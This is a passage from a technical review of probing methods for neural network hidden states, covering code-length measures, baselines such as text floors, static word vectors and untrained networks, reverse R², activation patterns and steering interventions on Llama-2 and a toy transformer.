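where $q_s(y_j \mid h_j)$ is the probability that a probe trained on all the blocks before $B_s$ gives to the correct label of row $j$. The code is short if the probe predicts well after seeing only a few examples. In a second method, the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights as well as the labels, and saves bits by sending weights less precisely when their exact values matter little.

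Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's first layer, the probe's accuracy was 97.5% for the real tags and 91.9% for the random ones. The code lengths differed far more. The online code was 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones, and the variational code was 85 and 470. Sending the real tags without the hidden states would have taken about 5100 kilobits. On the layer below, which holds ELMo's word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the real tags still had the shorter online code, at 173 kilobits compared with 302.

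The same method can compare a linear probe with a nonlinear one. If the nonlinear probe has the shorter code, its better predictions more than made up for the extra examples it needed. But a short code doesn't show that the probe uses the intended property, because a correlated property may be just as easy to learn.

### Molecules with composition removed

*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026) focuses on correlated properties. It tests the same kinds of probe on neural networks that model molecules and materials rather than language. These networks take the elements and positions of atoms and predict properties such as energy. Steier wanted to know how much information their hidden states contain about a molecule's geometry beyond its composition, meaning its elements and their proportions.

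Steier ran 2000 small organic molecules from the QM9 dataset through ten models and averaged each molecule's hidden states over its atoms. The main target was the HOMO–LUMO gap, the energy difference between a molecule's highest occupied and lowest empty electron orbitals. The gap depends on composition and geometry, and a linear function of composition alone explains about 39% of its variance.

Next, Steier removed composition from the hidden states. Let each row of $Z$ contain a molecule's fractions of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine, along with its number of atoms. An OLS fit predicts the hidden states $X$ from $Z$, and subtracting the prediction leaves

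$$X_{\text{geom}} = X - Z\hat\beta .$$

The weights $\hat\beta$ came only from training molecules. Ridge probes on this remainder predicted the gap with an $R^2$ between 0.081 and 0.533 across models. The score depended most on what the model had been trained to predict. PaiNN scored 0.533 after training on the gap itself and 0.310 after training on energy. Steier also found that geometry added information beyond composition in crystals. For the band gap, a related property of solids, composition alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.530 and the best model's hidden states gave 0.723.

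To check the removal, Steier tried to predict the average mass of a molecule's atoms, which depends only on composition. Ridge scored about 0 on every model tested, while boosted trees scored between 0.68 and 0.95. In a separate test, Steier used a neural network with two hidden layers to predict the gap from the same remainders.

| Model | Mass, ridge | Mass, boosted trees | Gap, ridge | Gap, neural network |
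|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaiNN | – | – | 0.534 | 0.833 |
| ViSNet | −0.003 | 0.89 | 0.468 | 0.789 |
| MACE, pretrained on varied materials | −0.003 | 0.95 | 0.363 | 0.753 |
| ANI-2x | −0.002 | 0.93 | 0.327 | 0.607 |
| SchNet | −0.003 | 0.85 | 0.260 | 0.470 |
| DimeNet++ | −0.003 | 0.68 | 0.241 | 0.345 |
| MACE, trained on QM9 energies | −0.003 | 0.71 | 0.100 | 0.439 |

Steier concludes that boosted trees give inflated scores and recommends linear probes for hidden states from which a researcher has removed information. But the trees were scored on molecules outside the training set, so they were not just fitting noise. As Steier acknowledges, OLS removes only the linear effect of composition, so its nonlinear effects remain.

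A small example shows how much can remain. Let composition be a single number $z$, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let two coordinates of the hidden state be $z^2$ and $z^3$. Removing the best linear prediction from each leaves

$$r_1 = z^2 - \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad r_2 = z^3 - 0.6z .$$

Both $r_1$ and $r_2 = z(z^2 - 0.6)$ have zero covariance with $z$, so a ridge probe for $z$ has an $R^2$ of 0. But $r_1$ determines the magnitude of $z$, and once that is known, the sign of $r_2$ determines the sign of $z$, except at a few isolated values. A nonlinear probe can therefore recover composition almost perfectly after it has been linearly removed.

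The ridge scores of about 0 are also weak evidence that the removal worked. Average atomic mass is a weighted sum of the element fractions, so after the OLS prediction is subtracted, it has exactly zero covariance with every coordinate of the residual on the training molecules. Ridge would therefore have scored about 0 however much information about composition remained in nonlinear form.

### Does the neural network's gain come from geometry?

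The neural network raised the score of the MACE model trained on QM9 energies from 0.100 to 0.439. Steier takes this as evidence of rich geometric structure that needs a nonlinear probe. The mass result makes that uncertain, because the network may have recovered composition as the trees did, and composition helps predict the gap.

This must also have happened on three other models, where the network scored 0.833 (PaiNN), 0.789 (ViSNet) and 0.753 (the pretrained MACE). A prediction that is uncorrelated with the composition features can't explain any of the 39% of the gap's variance that those features explain linearly, so its $R^2$ can't exceed about 0.61. At least 0.22 of the PaiNN score must therefore come from variance that composition already explains.

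The score of 0.439 for the MACE model trained on QM9 is below this limit, so composition could in principle account for the whole gain of 0.339. A comparison with DimeNet++ suggests that it doesn't. The boosted trees recovered atomic mass about equally well from both models, with an $R^2$ of 0.68 for DimeNet++ and 0.71 for MACE, but the neural network gained only 0.104 on DimeNet++. If recovered composition were the main cause, the gains would probably be more similar. This evidence is only suggestive, because a neural network may recover composition differently from boosted trees. Running the same neural network on atomic mass would test this.

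A better test would train two neural networks to predict the gap without removing anything, one from composition alone and the other from composition and the hidden states together. If the second network reliably predicts better, the hidden states contain information beyond composition that such a network can use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* defines this improvement as usable conditional information. Repeating the test with linear probes would show how much of the improvement needs a nonlinear probe. The same test would suit language models, with country membership in place of composition and latitude in place of the gap.

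Comparing two molecules with the same formula rules out composition as an explanation for a probe's accuracy. Steier formed 38,784 such pairs and trained a linear classifier on the difference between the two hidden states to predict which molecule had the larger gap. Accuracy ranged from 66.5% for the MACE model trained on QM9 to 94.6% for PaiNN. Using only the part of the hidden states predicted from composition gave 52.5%, about chance. Each molecule appears in about 40 pairs, so the scores could be too high if the same molecules occurred in both training and test pairs.

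This result shows that the hidden states contain geometry, but not that the removal worked. Two molecules with the same formula have the same composition features, so OLS subtracts the same vector from both and leaves their difference unchanged. Steier used only a linear classifier on these pairs. If a neural network did clearly better on pairs of molecules it had never seen, composition couldn't explain the gain.

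## Does a high linear score show that the model represents the property?

A high linear score is evidence that the network has computed the property, because a linear probe can compute little by itself, but the score may have a simpler explanation. The input text may reveal the property directly, or ordinary word associations may be enough to predict it. A wide enough network can also make a property linearly decodable without any training. Researchers have built a baseline for each of these explanations, and some well-known probing results do much better against these baselines than others.

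### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares every probe score with two reference points. The floor is the highest $R^2$ that anyone could reach from a simple description of the input, without using the model. The ceiling is the highest $R^2$ that anyone could reach from the whole input. If $T$ is the target, $O$ the simple description and $I$ the whole input, they are

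$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)$ is the variance that the target still has for someone who knows $O$. The gap between the two is the headroom. A probe on the hidden states usually scores somewhere in this gap, and Garg reports how far up it gets:

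$$\text{share of headroom} = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}} .$$

Probes with very different scores can recover similar shares of the headroom, the gap between the floor and the ceiling. Garg probed scGPT, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends partly on how thoroughly each cell was sequenced. On one dataset, the probe's $R^2$ was 0.81, but sequencing depth alone gave a floor of 0.60. With a ceiling of 0.97, the probe recovered 57% of the headroom. On another dataset, the probe's $R^2$ was 0.57, but the floor was 0.13, so it recovered 52%.

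A lower score on a new dataset can reflect a lower ceiling rather than worse hidden states. Garg also trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies. To weight the studies correctly, a transformer has to infer how much their true effects differ, which isn't given in the input. When Garg switched to noisier studies, the probe's $R^2$ for this quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.34. The ceiling also fell, from 0.76 to 0.40, because noisier studies contain less information about the quantity, and the probe's share of the headroom stayed at about 85%.

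### What a place's name gives away

For the place and date probes of Gurnee and Tegmark, Garg computed the floor from spelling alone. The simple description was a count of every run of two to four characters in the name. Garg fitted ridge regression, boosted trees and a neural network to these counts, using the same training names as the original probes, and kept whichever did best on validation data. Spelling reflects the local language, and about a quarter of the world places had a more direct clue because their names included a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County".

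The ceiling is unknown here, so Garg set it to 1. The results for Llama-2 were:

| Dataset | Spelling floor | 7B probe | 70B probe | 7B share of headroom | 70B share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
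| Songs, films, books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

Spelling explains more than half of the variance in world coordinates, but the probes recover 63–77% of the headroom above the spelling baseline for world and US places, so spelling alone doesn't account for their scores. The evidence is even stronger for the release dates of songs, films and books. The spelling baseline for these dates may be low, however, because the test set contains only creators who are absent from the training set, so a predictor can't reuse what it learned from one artist's titles.

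For New York City, the 70B score is within the floor's 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37, and the 7B score is below it. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that large enough models could form detailed maps of individual cities, since the largest model did best on this dataset. Garg points out that larger models may simply make better use of borough names and street numbers. We can't tell from the published scores which explanation is right.

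These floors, unlike the formal definition, count only what a predictor can learn from the training names. The letters of a name usually identify the place, so someone with an atlas could predict its coordinates almost perfectly from them, but Garg's spelling floor leaves out that knowledge. The headroom is therefore what Llama-2 adds from its own training, and a better text predictor would shrink it. Setting the ceiling to 1 has the opposite effect, making the shares too low if the true ceiling is lower. Garg treats the shares as approximate for both reasons.

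Hidden states that score below the floor may still add information, because they may have lost some of the spelling while gaining something else. A fairer measure is the usable conditional information, which is how much the hidden states improve a prediction that already uses the simple description. Garg measured it on the Othello transformer but not on the New York places.

### Othello boards and true statements

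In Othello, the sequence of moves determines the board, so the ceiling is 1. Garg's description recorded whether anyone had played on a square, which player had done so and how many moves ago, but ignored all flips. Classifying squares as black, white or empty from this description gave a floor of 80% accuracy. The linear probe reached only 74% on these labels, and adding the hidden states to the description didn't improve a linear prediction. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", the floor was 81% and the linear probe reached 99%, which is 92% of the headroom. The linear probe therefore decodes the effect of the flips, but only with the relative labels.

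A neural-network probe for black, white and empty reached 89% and recovered 45% of the headroom. Garg trained it on only about 4700 positions per square, which may be why it did worse than earlier nonlinear probes.

Garg also checked a 2023 study in which Marks and Tegmark reported that language models represent the truth of a statement along a linear direction. The floor was the accuracy reached using only counts of words, word pairs and short runs of characters. It was near the 50% expected by chance on most of the study's datasets, but 97–99% for statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. For example, a "larger than" statement that contains the word pair "than ninety" is probably false. High probe accuracy within the number-comparison datasets is therefore weak evidence that the model represents truth.

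Testing on a different dataset is more informative, because most wording cues don't carry over. When Garg trained the text predictor on both number datasets and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it scored 49%, while the published probes scored 97%. But probes trained only on "larger than" statements scored 7% on "smaller than" statements with Llama-2-13B and 55% with the 70B model. The text predictor scored 0%, because every cue it had learned now predicted the wrong label. The 13B probe had apparently learned much the same cue. The claim about truth is best supported when the training data include both a relation and its opposite.

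### When the wording is the answer

A text floor can also be so high that a probe has almost no room to exceed it. In 2024 Chen and colleagues reported probes that decoded a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat with 94–98% accuracy. Garg's text predictor reached 92–98% on the same conversations. Language models had written these conversations while playing users with the given attributes, so the attributes were plain in the text. The results therefore leave open whether the model represents its users.

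*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar difference between targets when comparing hidden-state probes with predictors that use only the prompt. In predicting whether the model's answer was correct, the probe led by 2.4 percentage points, which is within the variation between test folds. In predicting whether the model refused or made up an answer, it led weighted word counts by 7.4 points, about four times that variation.

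Inputs with misleading wording give a probe more room to outperform text-only predictors. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B predicted which capabilities a query requires, on three separate scales. On 220 queries with deceptive wording, the probes got all three right 60% of the time, compared with 36–39% for three text-only predictors. This gap is better evidence that the model represents the property than a high score on ordinary queries, but it rules out only the text cues that those predictors could learn.

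### Static word vectors

Spelling is a crude baseline because it ignores what words mean. Barenholtz used a stronger baseline, static word vectors. Each word has one fixed vector, computed from the words that tend to occur near it in a large body of text. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and fitted the same kind of ridge probe to these averages for Gurnee and Tegmark's world places and historical figures.

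Three standard sets of word vectors, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, gave an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Llama-2-7B reached 0.88 and 0.78. Its hidden states have more dimensions, but that doesn't explain the difference, because reducing them to 300 principal components, the size of the word vectors, lowered $R^2$ by at most 0.02. The splitting of names into tokens doesn't explain it either. Averaging the model's input vectors over all of a name's tokens gave only 0.52 to 0.60, so most of the gain comes from the layers.

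One thing the layers may do is work out which place or person a name refers to. Averaged word vectors can't distinguish two towns with the same name. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. For the test items with such a vector, the results were:

| Representation | Latitude $R^2$ | Longitude $R^2$ | Median error (km) | Year of death $R^2$ | Median error (years) |
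|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, word average | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| fastText, word average | 0.59 | 0.62 | 3038 | 0.62 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, word average | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The article vectors match Pythia-2.8B on coordinates, and on year of death they match Llama-2-7B to within the margin of error. Llama's score is about half of the way from the article vectors' score to the maximum of 1 on coordinates, and about a tenth of the way on year of death.

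The $R^2$ values understate the transformers' advantage. Pythia and the article vectors have about the same $R^2$ on places, but Pythia's median error is half as large. Pythia must therefore locate most places more accurately but make more very large errors, which count heavily in $R^2$.

The article vectors have two advantages over a transformer. Barenholtz matched each name to the correct article, while a transformer has to infer the place or person from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. Barenholtz therefore treats them as proof that fixed associations can produce most of the score, not as a fair comparison with a transformer.

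### Countries and centuries

Much of the score depends only on finding the right country or century. Predicting each place's coordinates as the average of the training places in its country would give an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Doing the same with centuries would give 1.00 for year of death. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for Llama and 0.06 for GloVe. Barenholtz concludes that the transformers' advantage is mostly coarse sorting, which richer word associations could also provide. Places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions, and people from one century share events and vocabulary.

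Another test by Barenholtz suggests that Llama's hidden states contain more local geography than this. Barenholtz subtracted everything that country membership could linearly predict from the hidden states and trained a new probe on the remainder. Its overall $R^2$ was about 0, as expected, but its correlation with latitude within countries rose to 0.55. The original probe probably missed these local differences because they make up only about 4% of the variance in latitude. When Barenholtz also subtracted what the static word vectors could predict beyond country membership, the correlation fell only to 0.46. So the hidden states contain some local geography that averaged word vectors lack, although it might still come from richer associations.

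None of the representations gave a map that worked on a new continent. When Barenholtz trained the probe on four continents and tested it on the fifth, Llama's $R^2$ was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and the static vectors also had negative scores. The transformers kept a small advantage on held-out periods of history, where Llama scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors tested scored below 0. A model that fails on a new continent may still have a map. If the map is curved in the space of hidden states, a linear formula fitted to four continents need not work on the fifth.

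Word vectors also reproduced some results about feelings. In a 2026 study, Tagliabue and colleagues reported that a direction in language models separates sentences about painful situations from control sentences. Barenholtz's static vectors separated them with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the language models. But they were much worse at separating pain from intense positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71), which the models' directions did separate. On short stories written to convey one of twelve emotions without naming it, static vectors picked the right emotion 41–51% of the time, compared with about 8% by chance. The stories evidently still contained words that usually accompany the emotion.

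### Why word statistics contain a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why such simple vectors contain places and dates. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other. Static word vectors approximately encode the largest patterns in the table

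$$M_{ij} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j} .$$

Suppose the words are years, and how often two years occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the gap between them. Every row of the co-occurrence table then has the same pattern, shifted along the timeline. The main patterns in this table are waves, so each principal component of the word vectors rises and falls smoothly with the year. A linear probe can recover the year because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, as in a Fourier series. Each additional wave makes the prediction more precise. For months, which repeat, the two slowest waves are a sine and a cosine, which together form a circle.

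Karkada and colleagues removed from the text every sentence that mentions two months together, and the circle of months still appeared in vectors of moderate size. Many other words also vary with the season, so their co-occurrences with the months still reveal the months' order.

This theory also makes it harder to separate word statistics from a model of the world. Nearby places are mentioned together in text partly because they are near each other, so a vector built from these statistics contains real geographical information. Barenholtz's baseline shows that a linear probe can find much of this information even when the name hasn't been processed in context. The baseline can't show whether a transformer merely stores associations or organises them into something more like a map, and Barenholtz doesn't claim that it does.

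### Untrained networks

Training may not be necessary either. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that a wide enough network with random weights can make many properties linearly decodable. Let $\psi_\omega(x)$ be a feature of the input $x$ with random settings $\omega$, such as a neuron with random weights. Suppose that the property $z$ is a weighted average over all possible settings,

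$$z(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)] .$$

Now draw $d$ features at random and give feature $i$ the probe weight $\beta(\omega_i)/d$. The probe's output is the average of $d$ independent terms, each with mean $z(x)$. If no feature exceeds $K$ in size and the mean of $\beta^2$ is at most $B^2$, the expected squared error is at most

$$\frac{K^2 B^2}{d} .$$

Doubling the number of features halves this bound, and the features themselves never learn anything.

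This result explains less when $B$ is large. $B$ is small for properties that change smoothly with the input, but it may be enormous for an irregular one, such as latitude as a function of the letters in a name. The result also shows only that good weights exist, but a ridge probe's weights have to be estimated from limited data. With many random features, ridge regression approximates kernel ridge regression on the raw input, so probing an untrained network is another way to measure what a probe could learn from the input alone.

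In some studies, probes on an untrained network score almost as well as probes on the trained one. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applies linear probes to a graph transformer that designs molecules. Probes on an untrained copy came within 0.036 of the trained model's score on every chemical property, and for drug-likeness the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. High scores in this study reflect the architecture and the atom descriptions it receives as input, so they don't show that the model learned any chemistry.

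Control tasks with random labels can miss this problem. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) trains probes to predict which of an AI agent's actions depend on earlier ones. In its customer-service tasks, the agent usually finds the user, looks up the order and then changes or cancels it, so predictions from the actions' positions alone reached an AUROC of 0.792. A probe on an untrained version of the language model Qwen3-32B reached 0.755, and adding the untrained model's hidden states to position did not improve predictions. Yet the probe on the untrained model clearly beat a control with shuffled labels.

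*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing trained networks with randomised ones as a standard statistical test. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a faulty analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper also suggests partly randomised networks and partly trained checkpoints, which can answer narrower questions. For example, probing a network with trained input vectors but random layers would show how much of the score comes from the vectors.

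### Predicting the hidden state from the property

Even when a linear probe scores higher on a trained network than on an untrained one, the property may account for very little of the trained network's hidden states. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore propose three further tests of whether a network is what they call a linear world model, meaning that its hidden states are mostly a linear function of the chosen properties.

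The first test is reverse $R^2$. It is the score of an encoding probe, which predicts the whole hidden state from the properties. With $f$ for the hidden state and $z$ for the properties,

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|f - \hat f(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|f - \mathbb{E} f\|^2} ,$$

where $\hat f(z)$ is the best linear prediction. Suppose that a hidden state has 200 uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, and that two of them are the properties of interest. A decoding probe gets both properties exactly right, so the forward $R^2$ is 1, but the reverse $R^2$ is only 2/200, or 0.01.

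A linear prediction of the representation from $r$ properties can vary in at most $r$ directions. Reverse $R^2$ therefore can't exceed the share of variance in the top $r$ principal components. Kutluozen and colleagues divide reverse $R^2$ by this limit to compare networks whose variance is spread differently.

The second test, spectral concentration, rescales the top $r$ principal components to equal variance and measures how much of their variance the properties linearly predict. It shows whether the properties align with the network's leading directions. The third test trains a decoding probe under one set of conditions and applies it under another, such as a new visual style.

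Kutluozen and colleagues first tried these tests in a simulation with two properties. They turned the properties into 256 random cosine waves and fed the waves to a small neural network. With 1024 output coordinates, both the trained and the untrained network had a forward $R^2$ of about 1. Reverse $R^2$ was about 0.2 for the untrained network and 0.99 for a network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights like the one in ridge regression.

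Training without weight decay gave a reverse $R^2$ of 0.78, although the forward score was still 1.000. This is probably because reading a property from a low-variance direction takes a large weight, so weight decay pushes the network to give the property more variance. The other two tests separated the networks less clearly at this width. Spectral concentration had risen to 0.71 for the untrained network, and its probe was now nearly as accurate as the trained network's on values outside the training range.

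### Results on vision transformers

To test real models, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two visual styles and probed image networks for the positions of four people and two animals. These are averages over the two styles:

| Network | Forward $R^2$, trained | Forward $R^2$, untrained | Reverse $R^2$, trained | Reverse $R^2$, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.257 | 0.023 |
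| DINOv3, base | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.188 | 0.023 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.169 | 0.024 |
| CLIP | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.174 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-50 (not a transformer) | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.325 | 0.220 |

The untrained networks had surprisingly high forward scores, and the untrained ResNet-50 scored slightly higher than the trained one. Reverse $R^2$ separates trained from untrained transformers far more clearly. The trained DINOv3 base model reached only 31% of its highest possible reverse $R^2$, so it is far from a linear world model. Probes decoded positions from larger DINOv3 models as well or better, although positions explained less of the variance in those models' representations.

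The penalty strength strongly affected the comparison. With a fixed penalty of 1, the untrained DINOv3 base model had a forward $R^2$ of 0.33, half its score with a tuned penalty. Its hidden states had much less variance than the trained model's, so the same penalty shrank its probe weights more. A fixed penalty can therefore make training look more important than it is.

Probes trained on one visual style partly worked on the other. For the trained DINOv3 base model, the average correlation between predicted and true positions across styles was 0.46, compared with 0.10 for the untrained model. This is evidence that training produced directions for position that don't depend entirely on style.

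A high reverse $R^2$ doesn't show that the model learned the property, however. On dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, the untrained DINOv3 base model had a reverse $R^2$ of 0.61 and the trained one 0.09, although the properties could be decoded better from the trained one. When an image contains a single object, its position and size account for much of the variation in the pixels, and an untrained network can preserve that variation.

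A low reverse $R^2$ doesn't show that a property is missing either. Kutluozen and colleagues note that a property stored faithfully along a curve also scores low. Suppose a hidden state is the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, with $\theta$ spread evenly from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. The angle determines the hidden state completely, but a linear prediction from $\theta$ explains none of the cosine and only part of the sine, so the reverse $R^2$ is $3/\pi^2$, or about 0.30. Using $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ as the named properties would raise it to 1.

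Language models also have to store many properties at once, so any one property will usually take up a small share of the variance. Kutluozen and colleagues don't expect general-purpose models to be linear world models. A low reverse $R^2$ is evidence against the claim that a model is organised mainly around place or time, but the model could still represent both.

### Does the model use the information?

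None of these baselines shows whether the model uses what the probe finds. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that decodability doesn't imply use, and they tested use separately by intervening on a single neuron in Llama-2-7B. The neuron's activation had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts saying that a song, a film or a book "was written in 19", held the neuron at different values and recorded the most likely next tokens. The predicted decade changed with the neuron's value for all three works. Unlike results from static vectors and text floors, this is evidence that the model uses information about dates. But the experiment covers only one neuron and three works, and it doesn't test the direction found by the ridge probe.

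## Can the direction found by a ridge probe be interpreted?

A linear probe's weights only describe how to predict a property from the hidden state. Linear probes have a reputation for being interpretable because these weights are easy to inspect. But a coordinate can have a large weight even if it contains no information about the property, and the weights can point in a direction that has no effect on the network's output. A ridge penalty can correct some of these misleading weights but not all.

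### Weights that cancel noise

Neuroscientists met this problem when they decoded brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two recording channels. Channel 1 picks up the signal of interest $s$ plus a disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat, while channel 2 picks up only the disturbance:

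$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d .$$

The best decoder is $x_1 - x_2$, which recovers $s$ exactly. Its weights, 1 and −1, have equal magnitude, although channel 2 contains nothing about $s$ and only serves to cancel the heartbeat in channel 1. Someone who used the weights to locate $s$ in the brain would wrongly conclude that both channels contain it.

A channel with no signal can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, two classes differ only in their average on channel 1, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Its output correlates with the class at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone and 0.04 for channel 2 alone.

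Overlapping features have the same effect in a transformer. In the earlier example with overlapping directions for "cat" and "happy", the "cat" probe has a weight of −0.75 only to cancel "happy".

### From weights to an activation pattern

Haufe and colleagues convert the weights into what they call an activation pattern, which describes how each channel changes with the decoded signal. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the channels and $\hat s = w \cdot x$ the decoder's output. The pattern is

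$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{\mathrm{var}(\hat s)} .$$

Each entry is the covariance between one channel and the decoder's output, divided by the output's variance. This is the slope of a regression that predicts the channel from the output. For several outputs, whose weights are the columns of a matrix $W$, the formula becomes $A = \Sigma W \Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}$, where $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ is the covariance matrix of the outputs.

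In the heartbeat example, suppose that $s$ and $d$ are independent, with variances of 1 and 9. Then

$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 9 \\ 9 & 9 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} ,$$

and the output has a variance of 1, so the pattern is (1, 0). It correctly shows the signal in channel 1 only.

For an OLS probe, $\Sigma w$ is the covariance of each coordinate with the target, so a researcher can find the pattern's direction without fitting a probe. If the target has two classes, this direction is the difference between the classes' average hidden states. Many researchers use that difference for steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden state during a run to change the model's output.

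Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, in which a signal and a stronger disturbance overlapped. The weights of an unpenalised logistic classifier had a correlation of only 0.44 with the signal's true pattern. A ridge penalty raised this to 0.76. After conversion, the correlation was at least 0.96 with or without the penalty. The classifiers also put large weights on a group of channels that contained the disturbance but no signal. These weights were so consistent across datasets that they would have passed a significance test.

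If two properties are correlated in the data, the pattern for one also includes the other, so a pattern for latitude might include directions for climate or language. Converting the weights to a pattern also can't make up for a decoder that extracts the signal badly. Finding out whether a network uses a direction requires an intervention, because neither the weights nor the pattern can show it.

### Two models for testing directions

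Emneby and colleagues ran such interventions along the directions of OLS and ridge probes. Their first model was a toy transformer trained on a hidden Markov process with three hidden states. At each step, the process moves randomly between these states and emits a token. An observer can't see the current state but can work out the probability of each state from the tokens so far. These three probabilities, which add up to 1, form the belief state, which is all the observer needs to predict the next token as well as possible.

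Shai and colleagues trained the transformer, which has four layers and 64 numbers per hidden state. They showed in 2024 that linear probes decode the belief state almost perfectly, but did not test the probes' directions by intervention. Emneby and colleagues fitted new probes on all 9840 possible sequences of one to eight tokens, weighting each by its probability.

To steer the toy model towards a chosen belief, they made the smallest change to the hidden state that would give the probe the corresponding output. For a probe with a single output, this change is

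$$\Delta h = \frac{\delta}{\|w\|^2}\, w ,$$

where $\delta$ is the desired change in the output. Because the correct next-token probabilities are known for every belief, the researchers could compare them with the steered model's predictions. The average squared difference is the intervention loss.

The other model was Llama-2-7B, and the target was birth year. The prompts had the form "{name} was born in 19", for people born between 1900 and 1999, so the next digit gives the decade. Emneby and colleagues averaged the ten possible digits, weighted by the model's probabilities, to get an expected decade between 0 and 9.

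Here they tested a direction $v$ of length 1 by swapping values between two people. They ran the model on one person's prompt and replaced the hidden state's value along $v$ with the value from another person's prompt:

$$\Delta h = (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\, v .$$

If the model uses $v$ for the birth year, swapping in the value of someone born in the 1980s should move the prediction for someone born in the 1920s from about 2 towards 8. The intervention loss is the average squared difference between the expected decade after the swap and the source person's true decade.

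### Distributed alignment search

For comparison, Emneby and colleagues also used distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues developed to fit directions by their effect under intervention. On Llama-2-7B, DAS starts from a random direction, performs swaps along it, and measures how far the output is from the source person's decade. Gradient descent then adjusts the direction to reduce this error. The fit doesn't take into account how well the direction predicts the birth year. On the toy model, DAS fits a plane instead of a direction, because the three probabilities add up to 1 and so only two can vary independently.

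Unlike DAS, ridge probes are fitted only to predict the target. Emneby and colleagues fitted about a dozen of them with different penalties and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss. These were the results:

| Model | Direction | Prediction error | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | OLS | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.000000012 | 89.8° |
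| Toy | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| Toy | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.72 | – |
| Llama-2-7B | OLS | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | – |

The prediction errors are mean squared errors on the data used for fitting. On the toy model, the OLS probe's error was about 40 times smaller than the ridge probe's, but steering with the OLS probe had almost no effect, and its intervention loss was about 110 times higher. On Llama-2-7B, steering with OLS left the intervention loss at 13.7, the same as with no intervention, while ridge and DAS roughly halved it.

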